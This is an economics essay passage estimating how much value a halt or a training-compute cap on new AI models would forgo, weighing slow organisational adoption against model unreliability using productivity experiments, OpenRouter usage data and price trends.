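Patel thinks the models are the problem. He borrows a question from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how skilled and enterprising immigrants can join an economy immediately if new things take so long to integrate. Companies hire strangers all the time, even though bad hires are costly and hard to spot in advance. Patel argues that an AI as capable as those workers should be easier to take on because it could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes, and each copy would be as good as the one the company had already tested.

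He also points to revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and in December 2025 he put AI companies' revenue at about a ten-thousandth of that. He thinks companies would willingly pay trillions for AI if it could replace those workers.

Revenue is a poor measure of value, however, because competition can keep AI prices low. When a $1 AI transcript replaces a $20 one, the AI company earns a twentieth of what the producer used to pay. The gap has also narrowed since Patel wrote. Claude Code alone was bringing in about $15 billion a year by August 2026.

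Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on organisations in their essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their main historical example is electricity, which had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Electrification brought large gains only after owners had rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

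They expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so each organisation may have to work out for itself how to use AI. They attribute only part of the delay to organisations, and also describe a gap between capability and reliability as a major barrier to useful agents.

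Factories had to reorganise themselves around the electric motor, whereas an immigrant can take a job designed for a person, ask colleagues what they want and learn from mistakes. Existing AI is still closer to the motor, because firms have to write down instructions, divide up the work and decide who checks it.

Patel's argument is therefore strong evidence that existing models cannot simply replace skilled workers. It is weaker evidence that the backlog is small, because a firm might still gain a great deal by reorganising around the models it has. Factories were able to profit from the electric motor without it becoming more like a worker. But the history of electricity doesn't show that every firm can do the same with AI, and some may reorganise and then find that errors cancel the gain.

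The two obstacles also affect each other. A firm that sets up easy ways to check a model's work can use a less reliable model, and a more reliable model requires less reorganisation. Slow firms and unreliable models can therefore both cause the same missed gain, so it would be wrong to divide the gain into separate shares that add up to the whole.

### How to tell slow firms from unreliable models

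The two explanations make different predictions about who uses AI, where they use it and what happens when they get help:

| What to observe | If slow organisations are the main obstacle | If errors are the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| New and old firms doing similar work with the same model | New firms gain much more | Both gain about the same |
| Different tasks in one firm | Use is low even where errors are cheap and easy to spot | Use is high there, and low where errors are costly or hard to spot |
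| The years after a firm adopts a model | Gains from that model keep growing | Gains soon level off until a better model arrives |
| Light users who receive training | Their output rises and they keep using AI | Their output hardly changes and many stop |

The evidence on new firms favours slow organisations as the explanation for the backlog. An official at the World Economic Forum told Gao that small start-ups are getting the most from AI, and that managers at large firms sometimes have a personal interest in avoiding change. Nicholas Bloom, a Stanford economist, finds that small firms and self-employed people adopt AI faster than large companies. But small firms may also lose less from a mistake, since they have fewer customers and less of a reputation to protect, so a fair comparison would need firms that lose similar amounts from a mistake.

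The pattern across tasks gives more support to the view that errors slow adoption. Programmers, who can check much of their work automatically, adopted agents quickly. Banks are holding back partly because they might have to pay if an agent buys something a customer doesn't want. Rob Hornby of the consulting firm AlixPartners told Peck that anyone who fears being liable "is just stopping the activity". Stopping may be sensible given what an error could cost, but a bank could also be overestimating the risk because it has never measured the agent's error rate.

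Another comparison is with people who work alone, who have no organisation to slow them down. Patel spent more than a hundred hours trying to use AI for his podcast and still paid a person to do the transcripts, while volunteers who rebuild video games changed their methods as soon as the tools were good enough. Both cases suggest that errors matter even without bureaucracy, but we can't use them to estimate how much a large company loses through slow management.

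A company could measure its own backlog more directly with a trial. It would give a random half of its light users training and time to reorganise their work, keep everyone on the same model for a year, and record how much acceptable work each group produced per hour, counting the hours spent on checks and corrections. If the trained group produced much more, the difference would be value the company could already have been getting from its existing model. If training made little difference, the company could repeat the trial with a more reliable model to see whether errors had been the obstacle.

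## How much new value comes from newer models and how much from wider use

A company could run both of those trials on its own staff, but nobody can run them on a whole economy. AI has spread to more people while the models have improved, so growth in its value combines the effects of both.

### Splitting the growth in value

The value a population gets from AI equals adoption, the share of people who use it, times the average value per user. When both rise, the growth has three parts:

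growth = (rise in adoption × old value per user) + (old adoption × rise in value per user) + (rise in adoption × rise in value per user)

Suppose adoption rises from 20% to 30% while better models raise the value per user from 10 units to 15. The average value per person, including non-users, rises from 2 units to 4.5. Of the 2.5 units of growth, 1 comes from adoption alone and 1 from better models alone. The remaining 0.5 requires both, because it is the extra value that new users get from the better models.

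We can credit the shared 0.5 to either adoption or better models. If adoption rises first, it adds 1 unit, and the better models then add 1.5 because more people are using them. If the models improve first, they add 1 unit and adoption adds 1.5. Both orders are equally valid as accounting, but the first is the relevant one for a halt, because adoption would continue without the better models. The halt would therefore forgo 1.5 of the 2.5 units, or 60%.

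That assumes adoption would have risen just as fast without better models. Some people start using AI because a new model can finally do their job well enough, as many programmers did with coding agents. If half the new users came for that reason, a halt would limit adoption to 25% and prevent 80% of the growth.

Value per user can also rise without a new model, as people get better at using the one they have. Suppose practice accounts for 2 of the 5 extra units per user, and adoption reaches 30% with or without the halt. The halt would then prevent only 36% of the growth. The totals are the same in all three cases, so we can't work out from the totals alone how much growth a halt would prevent.

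Near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, according to Elliot Stewart's October 2026 edition of *The Epoch Brief*. To add as much value as this wider use, better models alone would have to more than double the value per user over the same period.

### Experiments with older and newer models

The most direct way to measure what newer models add is to give similar people different models. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has done this twice, with 13 models each time. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks. When a model had ten times as much training compute (the computing power used to train it), translators worked 12.3% faster and earned 16.1% more per minute. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

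The second experiment comes from Merali (2025), a paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. It gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks such as revising a financial report or analysing a marketing test, which took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and $30 for work that expert graders scored at 5 or more out of 7.

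| Earnings per minute | Without AI | With any of the models | Extra for each year newer the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $0.69 | $1.24 | $0.23 |
| Base pay and bonuses | $0.73 | $1.79 | $0.44 |

By either measure, going from no AI to one of these models was worth about as much as two and a half years of model progress. People who don't yet use AI would therefore gain more from adopting it than from waiting for next year's model. Only the last column applies to people who already use it.

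The last column may be too high. Merali dated the group without AI to November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Unless the regression also separated that group from the rest, part of the apparent gain from newer models comes from having any AI at all. A few very quick finishes can also greatly raise average earnings per minute. People without AI took around 25 minutes per task, close to the overall average, so AI probably did not make everyone much faster. Task time is less sensitive to quick finishes, and it fell by 8% for each year newer the model was.

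Task time fell by 10.7% a year on analysis and writing tasks. On tasks that required several steps with other software, such as building a project chart and emailing it, it fell by 4.8% a year, which was not statistically significant. But participants had only a chatbot with limited access to tools, so the experiment largely left out what agents can do. It is weak evidence about uses like software development, where agents made the largest difference.

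### Better models, same quality of work

Merali also had the graders score the models' own answers to the analysis and writing tasks. The average grade rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models scored above 6. People averaged 3.5 working alone and about 4.35 working with AI, whichever model they had.

Human edits improved the weaker models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse. A firm that kept a person in charge of every report would have gained speed from the newer models but no quality. It could have gained more by using the best model's answers unedited, at least on short, self-contained tasks like these. So some of the benefit of a newer model appears only when a firm hands whole tasks to it instead of using it as an assistant, which is a change in how people use the model.

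Merali forecasts that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. To get this figure, Merali multiplies the share of tasks that AI can help with (19.9%), labour's share of the cost (57%) and the average gain on each task. That gain starts at 81% and reaches 175% after five years of better models, and Merali uses the 175% figure as the average for the decade. If the gain stayed at 81%, productivity would rise by 9.2%. Existing models could therefore provide just under half of the forecast increase, if people used them on all of those tasks.

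The calculation uses productivity gains where the formula requires cost savings, and the cost of a task cannot fall by 175%. A worker who becomes 81% more productive saves 45% of the labour cost, and one who becomes 175% more productive saves 64%. With those savings, existing models would raise productivity by 5.1% and improving ones by 7.2%, so existing models would provide about 70% of the total. Both versions of the calculation understate what newer models add, because they leave out tasks that AI can't help with today but could with a better model.

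### The MIT comparison

The MIT study of job tasks by Mertens and colleagues compared the leading models of 2025 with those of 2023 and 2024. The newer models did better by about the same amount on short and long tasks, and in nearly every job family.

Size, by contrast, helped mainly on short tasks, and models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) had only a modest advantage over smaller ones on long tasks. The patterns for size and release date both held when the researchers accounted for the two together, so newer models were better for reasons other than size.

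A small rise in a model's success rate can greatly increase the value of using it. Suppose the producer checks every podcast transcript and the AI's success rate rises from 60% to 70%, about the improvement that the MIT study found. The average cost per transcript falls from $17 to $15. A transcript costs $20 to make by hand, so the saving rises from $3 to $5, or by two-thirds. The increase is proportionally large because the older model was only just worth using. In Merali's experiment, the older models already helped a lot, so newer ones had less to add.

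The MIT examples included all the information needed, but Mertens and colleagues warn that connecting a model to a firm's own information may be difficult or expensive, especially for small firms. A firm that hasn't made that connection gains nothing from the extra 10 points.

### How quickly users change models

If newer models add a lot of value, users should move to them quickly. OpenRouter, a marketplace, lets developers send requests to hundreds of models through one connection, so switching models takes little work. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied three model releases there in early 2025. Use of each new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks.

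The releases differed in where their use came from. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of competing models did not obviously change. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, none of the comparable models lost users, and it was soon used more than any of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro also seemed to add to total use, although the version Fradkin observed was free and had usage limits.

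The growth that followed the Gemini releases is weak evidence that better models speed up adoption, because a large app could have joined OpenRouter in the same weeks, or existing Gemini users could have moved there from Google's own service. OpenRouter's customers also do an unusual amount of programming and role-play.

Fast switching doesn't prove that the new model is much better. Imagine 1,000 firms each save $100 a day with the old model and could save $101 with the new one. If switching costs nothing, all of them will switch, and the new model's share will go from zero to 100% while their total savings rise by 1%.

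### Users who stay

Other data from OpenRouter show some users staying with a model after better ones have come out. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens. Most new users of a model soon left, but about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using that model in the fifth month. People who started with these models later were much less likely to stay.

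Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "Glass Slipper" effect. In their explanation, many developers have a valuable job that no model can yet do, and they try each new release on it. When one works, they build their software around it and have little reason to switch. If this is right, a halt would stop new models from taking on the remaining jobs, but people would keep the value of the jobs that existing models already do.

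The explanation closely fits the idea of a reliability threshold, but the data don't test it. The researchers could not read the requests, so they don't know whether earlier models had failed at the same tasks. People who try a model in its first month may also be more enthusiastic than those who come later. The measure counts anyone who comes back to the model as staying, even a developer who has moved nearly all their work to a newer one.

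Most customers may not compare models much. Fradkin found that four popular coding and chat apps each used a mix of models, but *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which has OpenRouter data up to April 2026, found that only 35.8% of apps had used two or more models in the latest month. Some of the apps that used only one model may be able to save money by switching to another existing model, and those savings are part of the backlog.

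New releases often change the price as well as the quality, which makes it harder to tell why use has grown. Economists measure the response to price by its elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is 1, halving the price roughly doubles use and leaves total spending unchanged. Fradkin's study could not estimate the elasticity because that requires price changes for the same model. A later paper, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng, 2025), did estimate it. Growth from lower prices is due neither to adoption alone nor to better quality, and a halt would affect it only to the extent that new models make AI cheaper.

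### What spending and token counts miss

Estimates of value can differ widely depending on whether they are based on spending or tokens. Between January and April 2025, daily token use on OpenRouter grew about fivefold, from 50 billion to over 250 billion, while daily spending grew about 2.4-fold, from about $85,000 to over $200,000. Fradkin applied April prices to the whole period, so price cuts can't explain the difference. Customers must have shifted towards cheaper models, or towards requests with more input and less output, since input tokens cost less.

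AI spending and token use can also fail to reflect the value a newer model adds. Suppose a new model tidies podcast transcripts for the same $1 and with the same number of tokens as the old one, but its error rate is 10% instead of 30%. With checking, the producer now saves $9 a transcript instead of $5, but neither measure changes. Either can also rise with no gain in value, as when a model needs more reasoning to reach the same answer or a firm pays for a model its staff hardly use.

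### Open-weight models and falling prices

Many customers choose a cheaper model over the best one. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that the share of OpenRouter tokens from open-weight models grew to about a third by late 2025. Chinese open-weight models rose from as little as 1.2% of tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. Use stayed high after the first weeks of each major release, which suggests developers were doing real work with the models as well as trying them out.

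These customers give up little capability. In 2025, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. People who choose such a model evidently value the last few months of progress at less than the difference in price. Their choice is evidence against the view that most value comes from the newest models.

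The open models' market share is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were often used for tasks where mistakes do little harm. Role-play, casual chat and entertainment made up more than two-thirds of the use of DeepSeek, the most popular open family. Alibaba's Qwen models were an exception, since programming made up 40% to 60% of their tokens. The open models were also new. Their use rose when developers released better ones, and a halt to all advanced training would stop those releases too.

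Prices show a similar pattern. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The annual rate of decline was 75-fold just after a model first reached the score and 4.7-fold two years later. Estimates vary widely with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year.

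Such a fall in price will soon make today's capability affordable for almost everyone, but it usually comes from newer models that can reach the same score for less. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents, so even users who never wanted more than o3's ability gained from the newer model. Tabarrok (2026) makes a related argument in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to because the companies' own models are also getting cheaper at each level of performance.

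Under a full halt, prices would keep falling as chips and the software for running models improved, but probably much more slowly than they do now. According to Roodman and Bye, AI has become cheaper six times faster than computing power has.

Falling AI prices matter more for jobs in which the AI is a larger share of the cost. If the AI's price for a podcast transcript fell 13-fold, from $1 to 8 cents, the average cost with checking at a 30% error rate would fall from $15 to about $14.10, because nearly all of that cost is the editor's time. Long agent tasks would benefit much more. On the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 saved about $95 per attempt before costs and could spend up to $150. At a thirteenth of that budget, an attempt would cost about $12, leaving a saving of about $83 before the cost of checking. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article commented that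 the cost of a completed and checked task would fall much more slowly than the cost of reaching a given test score, and the transcript example supports this.

### A halt of one year or five

A halt to new models loses little value at first, because the best existing model is only slightly worse than the one that would have replaced it. The gap widens every year. If adoption over time is the same with or without the halt, the share of value lost depends only on how much better the newer models would have been. The amount lost also depends on adoption, because each new user goes without the better model.

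The table continues the earlier illustration. Without a halt, adoption starts at 20% and rises ten percentage points a year, reaching 70% after five years. "Merali's pace" means that newer models cut task time by 8% a year and that value rises in proportion to speed.

| Assumption | Share of that year's value lost after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Better models would have added 5 units per user each year | 33% | 71% |
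| Merali's pace | 8% | 34% |
| Merali's pace, and the halt halves the growth of adoption | 23% | 58% |
| Merali's pace, and the halt speeds up the growth of adoption by a fifth | 2% | 25% |

In the second row, the annual loss grows about 14-fold, from 0.26 units to 3.6, because after five years more than twice as many people are missing an improvement that is six times as large.

The last two rows show that the effect on adoption matters most for a short halt. A halt might slow adoption because fewer people would hear of a model that can do their job. It might also speed adoption up, if firms stopped waiting for better models. The one-year loss is 2% or 23% depending on which of these is assumed, a gap larger than what better models contribute in that year.

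Merali's pace is probably too low for tasks that firms could eventually hand off to AI. At the MIT study's pace, the AI's error rate would fall from 30% to about 22% in one year and 5% in five. The saving on each podcast transcript would rise from $5 to about $6.60 after one year, with an editor still checking. It would reach about $13.70 after five years, because the producer could stop having transcripts checked once the error rate fell below 10%. With the halt, the producer would miss out on nearly two-thirds of the possible saving by the fifth year.

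The loss after five years would be about $5 per court transcript instead of $8.70, because even without a halt, the AI would not yet be reliable enough for the court to stop checking. A halt of a given length causes the largest loss on tasks where hand-off would have become worthwhile during the halt.

The loss also continues after the halt ends. A model that would have arrived in 2027 might arrive in 2032, and until developers catch up, users remain worse off than they would have been without the halt.

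### A full halt or a cap on training compute

These calculations assume that no better models arrive. Many proposals would instead limit the computing power used to train any one model. Such a cap has almost the same effect as a halt if newer models are better mainly because they are larger, but much of the progress could continue if they are better because of improved methods.

Merali attributes 56% of the yearly fall in task time to growth in training compute and the other 44% to everything else, including better methods and users' own learning. If that split is right, freezing training compute would forgo about 5% of the value after one year and 21% after five, compared with 8% and 34% under a full halt. But the compute estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect, and models with more compute also tended to be newer, so the 56% may include some of the gain from better methods.

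Information from Anthropic suggests that methods now matter more. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that it had trained most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. A cap at 10²⁶ operations would therefore have allowed most of the year's Claude releases.

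A cap on training compute might not have allowed the most capable models. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the compute total includes the later stages of training, and worries that agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters would miss dangerous models. Another LessWrong user replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more compute. That user also guessed that recent improvements in method had cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third. At that rate, a cap would more often delay a new level of ability than prevent it.

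A single training run is also a small part of what a leading company spends on computing. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. The rest pays for serving customers, experiments and other work. A cap on single runs would not limit the experiments that lead to better methods.

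Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that a 10²⁶ threshold alone would miss some capable models and that the company had recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The lower threshold would determine which models regulation covers, without forbidding training above it. A training cap of 10²⁵ would be much closer to a full halt than a cap of 10²⁶, at least until methods improved.

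An agreement could also limit pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on this measure. They would cross a limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

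Pretraining loss leaves out large gains in capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored lower, at 137 compared with 149. A limit on loss alone would still have allowed o3 and the later Sonnets, so users would have lost much less than under a full halt.

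It would also have done less to slow the growth of capabilities, which is the purpose of a halt. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety risks. Anthropic proposes judging models by their final abilities, including whether they can escape monitoring and how much they help build their successors. Such limits would hold back fewer useful models only if developers could improve reliability at ordinary work without also improving the abilities the limits cover.
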